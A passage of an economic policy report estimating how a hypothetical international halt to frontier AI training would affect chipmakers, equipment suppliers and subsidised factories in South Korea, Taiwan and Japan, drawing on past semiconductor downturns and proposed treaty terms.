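Workers bore some of the losses through shorter hours and unpaid leave. About 240,000 people in Taiwan were on unpaid leave at the peak in early 2009, many of them in electronics. TSMC also dismissed several hundred employees that winter, but in May its founder and chairman, Morris Chang, offered them their jobs back.

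Unemployment in Taiwan rose from an average of 2.99 per cent in 2000 to more than 5 per cent at the end of 2001. Taiwan Review attributes part of the increase to factories moving to China, especially in textiles and simple electronics. Chipmaking itself supports few jobs. KDI estimates that each billion won of chip output in South Korea supports 2.1 jobs, compared with 10.1 in the average industry.

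Memory makers also cut production, though Samsung resisted until April 2023, months after SK Hynix and Micron had made cuts. The cuts helped prices recover, but idling factories lowered real output. KDI noted that output usually bottoms out three to six months after stocks of unsold chips peak.

New products completed the recovery. In the third quarter of 2001, TSMC's sales of wafers made with its newer processes rose 70 per cent, although its total sales rose only 2.4 per cent. Design & Reuse attributes much of the following quarter's improvement to Nvidia's graphics chips for Microsoft's Xbox. TSMC could make console chips in the same factories as other processors, so it didn't need its old customers to return.

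### Memory makers that did not recover

Hynix, the predecessor of SK Hynix, survived 2001 only because its creditors kept it alive. SK hynix (2002) reported that its revenue had fallen by 55 per cent to 3.98 trillion won, about $3 billion. The Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2001) counted four rescue programmes in a single year:

- In January, Korean banks agreed to buy $2.23 billion of Hynix's maturing bonds.
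- In May, creditors arranged a further $4.4 billion package.
- In June, Hynix raised $1.25 billion from investors abroad, who soon lost most of it as the share price collapsed.
- In November, the Korea Exchange Bank began another rescue worth billions of dollars.

The first three rescue loans to Hynix came to nearly $8 billion, about two and a half times the company's revenue for the year. The government owned or controlled several of the creditor banks after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, so competitors regarded the loans as state aid. In 2003 the United States imposed duties of about 44 per cent on Hynix's memory chips, and the European Union imposed duties of about 35 per cent. A government that rescued a chipmaker after a halt in AI training could face similar complaints.

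South Korea eventually benefited greatly from the rescue of Hynix. The company's board rejected a takeover by Micron in 2002, and SK Telecom bought control ten years later. SK Hynix's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was about 21 times Hynix's revenue in all of 2001.

Other rescues failed. Germany's Qimonda filed for insolvency in January 2009 while still negotiating a package of about €325 million from the state of Saxony, a Portuguese bank and Qimonda's parent company. Japan's Elpida, which NEC and Hitachi had formed from their memory businesses, received ¥30 billion from a state-owned bank in 2009 but filed for bankruptcy in 2012. Micron bought it the following year. Taiwan's government planned to combine its struggling memory makers in 2009, but the legislature refused to fund the new company.

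Germany, Japan and Taiwan all returned to growth within about a year of Qimonda's insolvency, but Qimonda itself did not recover. Its competitors gained from its failure because fewer makers were left to add to a surplus. Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductors* reported that the Bank of Korea had warned of a similar pattern in the early 2000s, when some foreign companies with large market shares disappeared. South Korea's success in memory chips is therefore partly due to downturns that removed its rivals.

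Today's leading exporters are much harder to bankrupt. SK Hynix lost a record 7.7 trillion won in 2023, but at its third-quarter rate it now earns that much in about nine days. Smaller suppliers that borrowed to expand for AI are in more danger.

### What economists estimate

Estimates that three institutions made in 2023 show how uncertain the effect of chip exports on South Korea's growth is.

| Institution | Assumed change | Estimated effect |
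|---|---|---|
| KDI | Export volume falls by 10% | GDP falls by 0.78% |
| KDI | Chip prices fall by 20% | GDP falls by 0.15% |
| Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry | Chip exports fall by 10% | Growth falls by 0.64 percentage points |
| Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade | Chip exports fall by 10% | That quarter's GDP falls by 0.16% |

Aju Daily (2023) reported the chamber's estimate, and Asia Business Daily's *Industrial Research Institute Forecasts 1.4% Economic Growth Rate This Year* reported the last estimate, which covers only the immediate effect. KDI's figures explain much of the disagreement because they separate volume from price. Each percentage-point fall in volume reduces real GDP about ten times as much as the same fall in price.

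Past downturns fit this distinction reasonably well. Chip exports fell by 24 per cent in 2023, which by the chamber's estimate should have reduced growth by 1.5 percentage points. Growth slowed by about 1.2 points, from 2.6 to 1.4 per cent. In 2019 exports fell by 26 per cent, but growth slowed by only about 0.7 points, probably because prices fell much more than volumes. Other factors also affected growth in both years, including higher interest rates in 2023, so this is only a rough test.

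The 2026 boom shows the same gap between prices and output. South Korea's National Assembly Budget Office estimated in June that strong chip exports could add 6.6 percentage points to nominal GDP growth in 2026 but only 0.8 points to real growth (Kim 2026, *Semiconductor exports riding AI boom could lift South Korea's growth rate*).

The older estimates probably understate how much a cut in chip production would now reduce real growth. Statisticians measure real growth in 2027 by valuing output at 2026 prices, and chips were extremely expensive in 2026. KDI (2026) expects this to "substantially" amplify the effect of any change in chip output.

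South Korea's chip exports were worth about 7 or 8 per cent of GDP in 2022, but about a third at November 2026's rate. If KDI's estimate of the effect on GDP rose in the same proportion, a 10 per cent fall in chip export volume would reduce GDP by more than 3 per cent. That is probably too high, because prices in November were above the average for the year. Even so, if memory makers responded to a halt by cutting production to protect their prices, they could cause a recession rather than just a fall in profits.

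KDI expects the economy to grow by 3.9 per cent in 2027 but warns that growth could fall sharply if AI investment contracts. It names delays to American data centres and more expensive borrowing as possible causes, and a halt could bring both.

Haver Analytics observes that Taiwan's growth follows its exports unusually closely for a mature economy. In a 2023 briefing, the US International Trade Commission put chips at 13 to 15 per cent of Taiwan's GDP. At 14 per cent, a 10 per cent fall in the industry's value added would directly reduce GDP by 1.4 per cent, before any effect on construction or household spending. The industry's share is probably higher now, and the calculation does not account for how quickly other industries could take on the freed workers and capital.

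### Which downturn a halt would resemble

The 2001 crash is the best single guide to the effects of a training halt. Internet traffic kept growing during the crash, roughly doubling every year by most estimates. But telephone companies had built networks for much faster growth, so they could carry the extra traffic for years without ordering much new equipment. Chip orders would fall after a halt for the same reason if data centers had been built for AI use to triple and it only doubled.

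In September 2026 the Bank of Korea compared Nvidia's practice of funding its customers' chip purchases to the dot-com bubble, according to IntelliNews' *Bank of Korea flags semiconductor inflation risks* (2026). The bank also warned that companies set up specifically to own data centres may hide some of the debt.

The 2018–19 slump is a better guide than the other two downturns to a halt that left inference growing as planned. The other two began when households and companies bought fewer goods of many kinds. In 2018–19 the buyers were cloud companies, as they would be in a halt, and for a few quarters they had more servers than they needed. Research chips freed by a broad halt would add to supply in the same way. Memory makers' profits fell steeply in 2019, but both economies kept growing and equipment sales were barely affected.

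A halt would be more dangerous for exporters than the 2001 downturn for several reasons, including their greater dependence on chips. Chips made up less than a tenth of South Korea's exports in 2001 and more than half in November 2026. In Taiwan, the chip industry's total sales in 2001 equalled only about 5 per cent of GDP, and its value added was smaller still.

Orders also depend on fewer companies now. The Bank of Korea says that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle account for 75 per cent of global AI investment in 2026. All five could respond to a halt in the same month, whereas the thousands of start-ups, telephone companies and PC makers that cut their orders in 2001 did so at different times. But the five are far richer than the start-ups were, so they are more likely to pay for what they have already ordered.

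The world economy was also weak in 2001, with the United States, Japan and Europe all slowing at once. A halt might come while the rest of the economy is healthy, and exporters could then sell more of their other products. But KDI notes that global growth relies heavily on AI investment, so the halt might cause a wider slowdown.

Low prices would do less to restore demand after a legal halt to training than they did in past slumps. In those slumps, cheap memory encouraged PC and phone makers to put more of it in each device. After a halt, cheap chips could still attract inference customers, but they could not bring back legal demand for banned training.

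Kim and Cho, in *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports*, found that South Korea's chip exports declined significantly after the United States tightened its controls on China in October 2022. The price of exported memory also fell. However, the controls were tightened during the post-pandemic slump, so their effect is hard to separate from that of weak demand for phones and PCs.

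Recovery might also have to come from a different product. Mobile phones, laptops and broadband revived chip demand after 2001, smartphones after 2009, and AI servers after 2023. The Bank of Korea expects robots and self-driving cars to become important sources of demand. Scher and colleagues' draft would exempt training for self-driving cars, but a car needs far fewer chips than a data centre, and neither robots nor self-driving cars are selling in large enough numbers to replace AI servers soon. TSMC and the memory makers could supply almost any new device from their existing wafer factories. Companies that specialise in stacking high-bandwidth memory or packaging AI chips would depend on the next product needing those skills too.

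## How the length and ending of a halt change the losses

Chip orders recovered from earlier downturns when buyers found new uses for chips, but after a halt, orders for research chips could return only when governments allowed training again. A six-month halt would mostly postpone orders. A halt with no end date would do more damage, especially to equipment makers, because chipmakers would put off new factories until they knew when training could resume.

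### How long a halt might last

Companies have so far delayed training only for weeks. In November 2026, Anthropic put off the main training run for its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic kept its chips in use for other research, so exporters lost nothing. Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

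People who want a halt for safety reasons usually want it to last years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's delay will hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, and argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a longer slowdown with China. *AI 2040*, a scenario from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, describes the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Suppliers might therefore see a six-month halt as the start of a much longer one.

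The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date. They suggest that governments could lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years successfully solving problems of AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence. Other possible conditions are strong controls on misuse and a single AI project under global monitoring. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

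A country could leave the proposed agreement on 12 months' notice, but only if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. It would also have to remove or permanently disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. If Taiwan or South Korea left to save its chip industry, it would have to give up many of the machines the industry needs.

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, proposes a more definite timetable in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would write the conditions for raising the limit on training. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

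Finke judges each way of ending a halt by several tests. Accuracy means the limits rise only when the risks have fallen, even if companies try to game the rule. Verifiability means everyone can tell whether the condition has been met. Sovereignty means a country can still leave if its view of AI changes. The table gives Finke's ratings for five of the options.

| Rule for lifting the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty |
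|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| No stated condition | Medium | High | Low |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |

Finke considers accuracy the most important test, followed by sovereignty and verifiability. A fixed time limit does badly on accuracy because the date can arrive before AI is safe. The recommended plan is meant to avoid this by using the five years to write better conditions.

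Finke's five-year period is a deadline for agreeing on conditions, and the limits could last longer if governments agreed on conditions that nobody had yet met. They could also end much sooner, because the agreement would probably collapse if the United States or China withdrew. A chipmaker would have to plan for a halt of anywhere between a few months and more than seven years.

### What idle factories cost

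Suppose a chipmaker spends $20 billion on a factory and writes off the cost over five years. The factory costs $4 billion a year whether or not it runs. If a halt leaves half of it idle, the chipmaker wastes $1 billion in six months and $4 billion in two years. If the halt outlasts the five years, the waste reaches $10 billion. The chipmaker also loses the profit on the chips it doesn't sell.

But a factory would probably not stay half idle throughout a long halt, because growing demand for inference would gradually fill it. If AI use doubled every year under a broad halt and chipmakers had planned to raise output by 70 per cent a year, their sales would equal 53 per cent of existing capacity in the first year, 78 per cent in the second and 88 per cent in the third. The factories would be full again by the fourth year.

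At those rates, the $20 billion factory would waste about $1.9 billion in the first year, $0.9 billion in the second and $0.5 billion in the third. The total would stay at $3.2 billion even if the halt lasted for decades. This assumes that inference keeps doubling and that chipmakers install no more machines, although some machines already on order would probably still arrive.

Equipment makers' losses would last longer. Chipmakers would need no extra capacity for AI chips until the fourth year, so ASML and Tokyo Electron could receive few expansion orders for about three years. Their backlogs would cover only part of that time.

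### What happens when training resumes

The effect of a six-month halt depends mainly on whether other AI use keeps growing as planned. If the world had 100 AI chips and planned to have 300 a year later, a broad halt in the first six months would cut purchases in that period by 45 per cent. When the halt ended, developers would want their research chips back, and purchases in the next six months would be 26 per cent above plan. Total purchases for the year would be unchanged.

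Factories might not be able to make that many chips in the second half of the year, so cloud companies that trusted the end date would have good reason to keep buying during the halt. Suppliers would lose much more if lenders doubted the date and stopped financing data centres, because six months without finance could delay construction well beyond the halt.

Developers would need more chips after a two-year halt than after a shorter one to restore research to its 19 per cent share. If AI use doubled each year, the world would have 324 chips after two years, all doing work other than research, so developers would need another 76. The next table compares a halt that continues with two that end after two years. In one, developers buy the 76 chips only after the halt. In the other, they know the end date in advance and buy them during the second year.

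| | Halt continues | Ends after two years, date unknown | Ends after two years, date known |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Second year | 78% | 78% | 115% |
| Third year | 88% | 130% | 109% |

*AI chip sales as a share of factory capacity at the start of the halt*

Figures above 100 per cent mean that some customers would have to wait or chipmakers would need more machines. If the end date were known, the factories could be full before the halt ended. If research resumed, equipment makers would also get new orders at least a year earlier than if the halt continued.

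The table assumes that developers can still afford and still want to train larger models, and that governments lift the limits all at once. Finke instead expects governments to raise the limits gradually, which would spread the new orders over several years.

### Why an unknown end delays new factories

Uncertainty about when a halt will end can delay a factory even if it leaves expected demand unchanged. Suppose a factory costs $20 billion to build. Before that cost, it would earn $36 billion in today's money over its life if the halt ended soon, but only $8 billion if the halt continued for decades. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the factory will earn $22 billion on average, for an expected profit of $2 billion if it is built now.

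Now suppose the company can wait a year to find out how long the halt will last. It builds only if the news is good, so it has an even chance of making $16 billion or nothing. That is worth $8 billion on average, or about $7.3 billion after a 10 per cent discount for the year's delay, so the company should wait. If the factory were certain to earn $22 billion, waiting would only delay a $2 billion profit, and the company should build at once.

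Bernanke (1983), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, showed that events with uncertain long-run effects can cause investment to slump because they temporarily raise the value of waiting for information. McDonald and Siegel, in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under ordinary assumptions a company may do best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. By that standard, the factory in the example would need expected earnings of $40 billion.

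Companies may also build smaller factories. Pindyck found in *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm* that even moderate uncertainty about demand makes a company's best capacity much smaller than it would be if the company could reverse its investment.

Uncertainty can also make extra capacity more attractive, as *To Buy or Not to Buy?* (2006) explains, because a company that can raise output when prices are high and cut it when they are low gains more from good years than it loses in bad ones. Memory makers have just had an extremely good year of this kind. But the argument assumes that a company can later undo its investment, and a chipmaker can't get back most of what it spends on a factory.

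Companies would have more reason to delay CoWoS lines and plants for stacking high-bandwidth memory than to delay wafer factories, which can switch to other chips. SK Hynix's policy of constructing buildings early and installing machines later is a sensible compromise, since the machines usually cost far more than the building.

Competition limits how long a company can delay building new plants. If Samsung built a memory plant during the halt and SK Hynix did not, Samsung could take SK Hynix's customers when training resumed. Each company would have to weigh that risk against the risk of an empty factory. The risk of losing customers is greatest while chips are scarce, so chipmakers might keep building through a halt that began during a shortage.

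Waiting also makes sense only if a company expects to learn something. Scher and colleagues' draft includes a review conference every three years, and chipmakers might postpone decisions until after each one. If they expected no change for a decade, they would have less reason to wait and could plan their factories around inference alone. Pindyck (1990) concludes in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that governments that want more investment need stable and credible policies. A long halt with a firm end date could therefore be better for new factories than one that might end at any time.

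### Four months' notice and the time to build a factory

Finke chose four months' notice for security reasons. If a country outside the agreement suddenly obtained enough chips to train a leading model, the members would need to resume training before it caught up. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so the members would have roughly that long to respond.

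A new chip factory usually takes two to three years to build and equip, and the wait for an EUV machine alone is now more than a year. Four months is about long enough to start new wafers in an idle factory and finish the first chips, but far too short to add capacity. If chipmakers had stopped expanding during the halt, its end could therefore cause a shortage.

The 12 months' notice in Scher and colleagues' draft would help chipmakers a little more, because packaging machines can arrive within that time. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, required two years' notice to withdraw. Two years would help chipmakers much more, but members of an AI agreement would be unable to respond to a rival during that time.

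### Stockpiling before a halt begins or ends

Chip sales might rise before a halt. Barnett warns that countries expecting a ban might stockpile computing to keep using it without inspection. Exporters would gain at first, but their sales would then fall further because buyers would already own chips they would otherwise have ordered later.

A fixed end date could have a similar effect during the halt. Finke notes that developers who were sure an agreement would not be renewed could spend its last months preparing to train again. Buying chips would be an obvious way to prepare. In the two-year example, the 76 research chips would raise second-year purchases by almost half.

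Developers would not want to buy chips too long before the halt ended. If a chip lasts five years and stands idle for one, its owner wastes a fifth of the price and has an older chip when training resumes. Owners could avoid the waste by using the chips for inference until then, but only if they had enough customers.

Companies buying chips before a halt ends would also have to trust its end date. The United States and Russia extended New START, their treaty on nuclear weapons, by five years shortly before it was due to expire in 2021. If governments extended an AI agreement in the same way, a company that had spent billions of dollars on research chips could lose heavily.

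Stockpiling would help exporters but could undermine the purpose of the halt. In the two-year example, developers would begin with 19 research chips and have 76 when the halt ended. They could immediately do four times as much research computing as before, and might make two years of progress in a few months. Governments could prevent this by capping chip sales, as Scher and colleagues' draft allows, but a cap would remove the orders that made a fixed date attractive to suppliers.

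### Which ending suppliers would prefer

Most suppliers would probably prefer a short halt with a fixed end date, which is easy to verify and lets them plan factories and machine orders. But a fixed date conflicts with the purpose of the halt, because it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. Suppliers would also have a strong reason to lobby against an extension. Finke warns that an expiry date gives interested parties an obvious moment to influence governments' decisions.

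Equipment makers have the most to gain from a fixed end date, since they depend on chipmakers' decisions to expand. Memory makers might not mind some uncertainty, because if it discouraged all of them from building, less new capacity would come into use and prices would fall less. Each memory maker would benefit from its rivals' caution, even while its own delays hurt equipment makers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron.

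Governments could reduce the conflict by treating planned increases in the training limit differently from emergency withdrawals. They could wait until experts agreed that the risks had fallen, then announce gradual increases two or three years ahead. Chipmakers would have time to build capacity, and no increase would happen merely because a date had arrived. Countries could still withdraw quickly if a rival broke the limit. But AI developers and their users would have to wait for better models even after experts had judged them safe to build.

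## Subsidised factories that could stand idle

Governments have helped pay for many of the factories that a halt could leave short of orders, so taxpayers would share the losses with shareholders and lenders. The most exposed large project is Rapidus, a Japanese chipmaker that depends on public money and does not yet have a large customer. TSMC's plants in Japan and the United States and the new memory factories in South Korea would attract orders more easily, though perhaps at prices too low to recover their cost.

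### When a factory is stranded

A factory is stranded when its expected future income, after running costs, is less than the investment its owners have yet to recover. The owners may still be better off running it than closing it, because closing it doesn't recover the money spent on construction.

Suppose a factory costs $15 billion and can make 300,000 wafers a year for five years. Staff and maintenance cost $1.2 billion a year, and each wafer needs $4,000 of materials and power. To recover the investment, even without interest or profit, the factory has to earn $3 billion a year above its running costs.

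| Price per wafer | Capacity in use | Yearly income after running costs | Total over five years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 100% | $3.6 billion | $18 billion | Recovers the investment |
| $20,000 | 60% | $1.7 billion | $8.4 billion | Stranded, but worth running |
| $12,000 | 100% | $1.2 billion | $6 billion | Stranded, but worth running |
| $12,000 | 40% | −$0.2 billion | −$1.2 billion | Cheaper to close |

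A factory can therefore run at full capacity and still be stranded. A subsidy doesn't prevent this, but it can shift the loss from the owner to taxpayers. If a government had paid half of the $15 billion, the owner would need to recover only $7.5 billion. At 60 per cent of capacity, the owner would make a small profit, while the project as a whole would lose $6.6 billion.

The next table compares the main projects. The public shares are estimates.

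| Project | Planned cost | Public share | Opening | Dependence on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidus, Hokkaido | Over ¥7 trillion ($45 billion) | 47%, or about 75% with loan guarantees | Late 2027 or early 2028; AI chips later | Low at first, high later |
| TSMC, Kumamoto | Over $20 billion in the original plan | Almost 40% | First plant 2024, second 2028 | Very low in the first plant |
| TSMC, Arizona | $165 billion | About a fifth | First plant 2024, second 2027 | High |
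| Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea | Over $500 billion | About an eighth, plus infrastructure | In stages from 2027 | High |

### Rapidus and its missing customers

Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded Rapidus in 2022 to make 2 nanometre chips in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido. According to press reports from early 2026, it plans to make about 6,000 wafers a month at first and 25,000 a month after a year.

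Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry oversees the Rapidus chip project. The ministry's *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要* puts the cost at more than ¥4 trillion for the 2 nanometre generation and at least ¥3 trillion for later ones. Rapidus had earlier expected to need about ¥5 trillion in all, according to Kyodo News' *Japanese government to invest 100 bil. yen in chipmaker Rapidus* (2025).

Japan had provided Rapidus with ¥2.6 trillion by June 2026, according to TechNews 科技新報's *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). Most of this paid for research, and ¥250 billion bought shares. METI plans to spend about ¥300 billion more on research in fiscal 2027 (April 2027 to March 2028). It also wants to buy another ¥400 billion of shares by fiscal 2029, as Tuoi Tre News reported in *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026). Public money would then reach ¥3.3 trillion, or 47 per cent of the planned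 cost.

Rapidus needs the extra share capital because it hopes to borrow about ¥2 trillion from banks (권, 2026, *日정부, 라피더스에 2029년까지 2.1조원 추가 출자 검토*). METI intends to use government guarantees to help Rapidus borrow. If the guarantees covered all the loans, the state would carry about three-quarters of the project's cost.

Rapidus has found public money more easily than customers. In April, METI's *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026) reported talks with more than 60 companies, about ten of which had received rough price estimates. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reported that none had committed to a large order by July. Rapidus announced 17 new partners in October, but their role is to help customers design chips, not to buy them. *Analysis-Japan’s $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (Okasaka and Nussey, 2026) cites an executive at one potential customer, who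 said the company could not go back to TSMC if a move to Rapidus failed.

METI planned for Rapidus to make chips for AI data centres first and for cars and robots later. Rapidus reversed the order on 3 December. *日本“全村希望” Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that potential customers now want more demanding chips, so production of some of them will start in the year to March 2029 or later. Citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, it identifies the delayed products as high-performance AI chips. Rapidus still plans to start making general-purpose chips in the second half of fiscal 2027, but even that date is uncertain because the company has reportedly struggled to make working on-chip memory (Shilov, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, November 2026).

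The new order makes Rapidus less dependent on AI in its first year but not much safer, because AI chips were supposed to bring the large orders. METI's plan also relies on Rapidus's own estimate that the supply of 2 nanometre chips will fall 10 to 30 per cent short of demand in 2030. If AI chips make up half of that demand, a halt that cut their sales by 69 per cent would reduce total demand by about 35 per cent and eliminate the shortage. A broad halt would cut sales by that much in its first year if AI use only doubled.

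A halt would take away Rapidus's best argument to customers. Akira Minamikawa, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Okasaka and Nussey that Rapidus could serve companies that can't get capacity from TSMC because their orders are small or low on its priority list. After a halt, TSMC would probably have room for their orders.

### Who would pay if Rapidus failed

Banks with state guarantees would be the best protected. Shareholders would lose their money first, and the state is the largest shareholder. Rapidus has raised ¥425 billion by selling shares, according to Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026), so the government's ¥250 billion is 59 per cent of the total. Its stake may grow, because the government also plans to take shares in exchange for several hundred billion yen's worth of factory buildings and equipment that it paid for, according to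 the market research firm TrendForce.

The state normally limits itself to 11.5 per cent of the votes, partly so that Rapidus can make decisions quickly. Its voting share can rise to 60 per cent if the company gets into financial difficulty, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Govt Invests More in Chipmaker Rapidus* (2026). The state also holds a "golden share", which lets it veto major decisions such as dissolving the company. These powers could keep Rapidus open but wouldn't recover the public's money. If Rapidus were dissolved, METI's terms would give the state no priority over private shareholders.

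The Japanese government would probably keep funding Rapidus after a halt. In METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026), the industry minister calls the company "a national endeavor that cannot afford to fail". METI (2025) expects no operating profit until about fiscal 2030 even if all goes well, so a halt in 2027 or 2028 would come while Rapidus still needed outside money. Taxpayers could pay more than the planned ¥3.3 trillion.

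Hokkaido would lose jobs and tax revenue too. By February 2026, 51 chip-related companies had decided to open offices or other sites in and around Chitose. More than 2,200 construction workers were working on the factory each day, but most of their jobs would end when it was finished anyway.

### TSMC in Kumamoto and Arizona

A halt would have little effect on TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, because it uses older processes of 12 to 28 nanometres, mainly to make chips for image sensors and cars. TSMC designed the plant to process about 55,000 wafers a month, and Sony, Denso and Toyota own small stakes in it. The second plant is more exposed because it will make 3 nanometre chips from 2028, as 张 reported from TSMC's October earnings call.

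TSMC's first Arizona plant makes 4 nanometre chips for customers that include Apple, AMD and Nvidia. The second will start making 3 nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned. Demand for Apple's phone processors gives the Arizona plants some protection from a training halt, but TSMC is expanding there mainly because of demand for AI.

Japan offered up to ¥1.2 trillion for the two Kumamoto plants, almost 40 per cent of their expected cost at the time, when TSMC still planned to make less advanced chips in the second. The United States awarded TSMC $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans for Arizona. The grants equal only 4 per cent of the $165 billion TSMC has said it will invest there. A tax credit for 35 per cent of eligible spending is much larger, and would be worth about $29 billion if half of that investment qualified.

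Both governments attached conditions to their subsidies. Japan requires at least ten years of production and can demand repayment if TSMC stops early. The United States pays its grants in stages as TSMC meets construction and production targets, and can reclaim them if TSMC breaks certain rules, such as limits on expanding in China. A plant could meet these conditions while running well below capacity.

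After a halt, the subsidy conditions could shift some of the loss to Taiwan. TSMC expects its foreign plants to reduce its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in later years. At the revenue it expects for the fourth quarter, 3 to 4 points would be $1.6 billion to $2.1 billion a quarter. To save money, TSMC would cut production abroad first. But it might then have to repay subsidies, and the American government wants more chips made in the United States. TSMC might therefore keep up production in Arizona and leave machines idle in Tainan.

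TSMC's shareholders would bear most of the loss, because TSMC pays for most of the construction. American taxpayers would be unlikely to recover tax credits for a plant that TSMC had finished and was still running at a low level.

### South Korea's new clusters

Samsung and SK Hynix are expanding in Yongin, south of Seoul, at a cost that 樊 put at over $500 billion. SK Hynix expects to open its first factory there in 2027. The companies will add more factories in stages, mostly for memory, so they can still postpone much of the spending.

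The government's main contribution is a tax credit that lets large chipmakers deduct 20 per cent of eligible investment from their tax bills. If $300 billion of the planned spending qualified, the credit would cost $60 billion, nearly three times what Japan plans to put into Rapidus. But a company receives the credit only for what it buys, and must pay the other four-fifths itself. Samsung and SK Hynix therefore have a much stronger reason than Rapidus to stop building if demand disappears.

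The state also helps with power lines, water supply and roads, and state banks offer cheap loans. Much of this infrastructure must be built before a factory opens, so the public could pay for power lines to factories that companies then postpone. Other industries might use some of the electricity and water, but few need as much of either as a chip factory.

The new memory factories would probably stay fairly busy after a halt, because they can switch from high-bandwidth memory to ordinary memory, but lower prices would hurt them. In the $15 billion example, a 40 per cent fall in price, as in past memory downturns, leaves a factory running at full capacity with only $6 billion after five years. A factory that opened in 2026 may recover its cost quickly at today's prices, but one that opened in 2028, after a halt, might never do so.

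Shareholders would bear most of the loss, including South Korea's public pension fund, which owns about 7 per cent of each company. Local governments would also lose revenue, because they receive a share of the tax on company profits. Samsung paid no corporate tax for 2023, after that year's memory slump, and the cities around its factories lost an important source of income.

### What else the factories could make

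Phone chips are the most natural alternative for 2 and 3 nanometre factories, but Rapidus, the Arizona and Kumamoto factories, and TSMC's plants in Taiwan would all compete for the same orders. Car chips would help less, since they brought in only 4 per cent of TSMC's revenue, or $1.9 billion, in the third quarter of 2026. Even doubling that would replace only about a fifth of the sales TSMC would lose if AI use only doubled.

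Low prices are a further obstacle. Most car chips use old processes, and a 28 nanometre wafer sells for roughly $3,000. The factory in the example spends $4,000 on materials and power for each wafer, so it would lose money on every one it sold at that price. Advanced factories therefore need carmakers that will pay for powerful automated-driving processors.

Defence ministries might pay high prices for a secure domestic supply, but they buy only 1 or 2 per cent of the world's chips, and many weapons use older types. A government could instead pay to keep a factory open. In the example, the factory that runs at 40 per cent of capacity loses $240 million a year. Japan might consider a subsidy of that size reasonable insurance against a Chinese attack on Taiwan, though it would recover none of the original $15 billion.

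### The display factory at Hakusan

A state-backed company in Japan has already lost the main customer for a new factory. Sony, Toshiba and Hitachi merged their small-screen businesses into Japan Display in 2012, with ¥200 billion from a state-backed fund. The company then built a plant in Hakusan, in central Japan, to make liquid-crystal screens for iPhones. The plant cost about ¥170 billion, and Apple advanced most of the money.

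The plant opened in late 2016, just before Apple began moving its more expensive phones to a different kind of screen. Japan Display stopped production there in July 2019. It still had to repay the advance from Apple, even though the plant had too few orders. In 2020 the company sold the land and buildings to Sharp and the equipment to a customer, reportedly Apple, for a total of about ¥71 billion, roughly two-fifths of the original cost. The state-backed fund eventually lost about ¥155 billion on its investment in Japan Display.

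Japan Display could sell the plant because Sharp still wanted to make the same kind of screen. If Rapidus failed during today's shortage, other chipmakers would probably compete for its EUV machines. If it failed because of a halt, those chipmakers would have spare machines of their own, and Rapidus might recover much less than two-fifths of what it had spent.

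## How the Netherlands and Japan accepted US chip export controls

At the urging of the United States, the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023 for security reasons. Their machine makers' sales to China then rose, mostly because Chinese factories bought large numbers of older machines. The Dutch government is now resisting an American bill that would cost ASML far more than the 2023 controls. A training halt would be harder to accept than those controls because no other buyer would replace the lost orders.

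### The refusal of EUV machines

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship an EUV machine that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had ordered for about $120 million. The first Trump administration began working with the Netherlands that year to block such sales, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). The licence ran out in 2019 before ASML shipped the machine, and the government did not renew it. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China.

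The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026) credits the first Trump administration with "successfully pressing the Netherlands" to stop the sales. The Dutch government gave no public reason at the time, since it does not discuss individual licences. But in December 2020 the cabinet adopted a confidential framework for judging exports of chip technology. The framework aimed to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as weapons, avoid strategic dependence on other countries, and preserve Dutch technological leadership.

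### The 2023 agreement and the rules that followed

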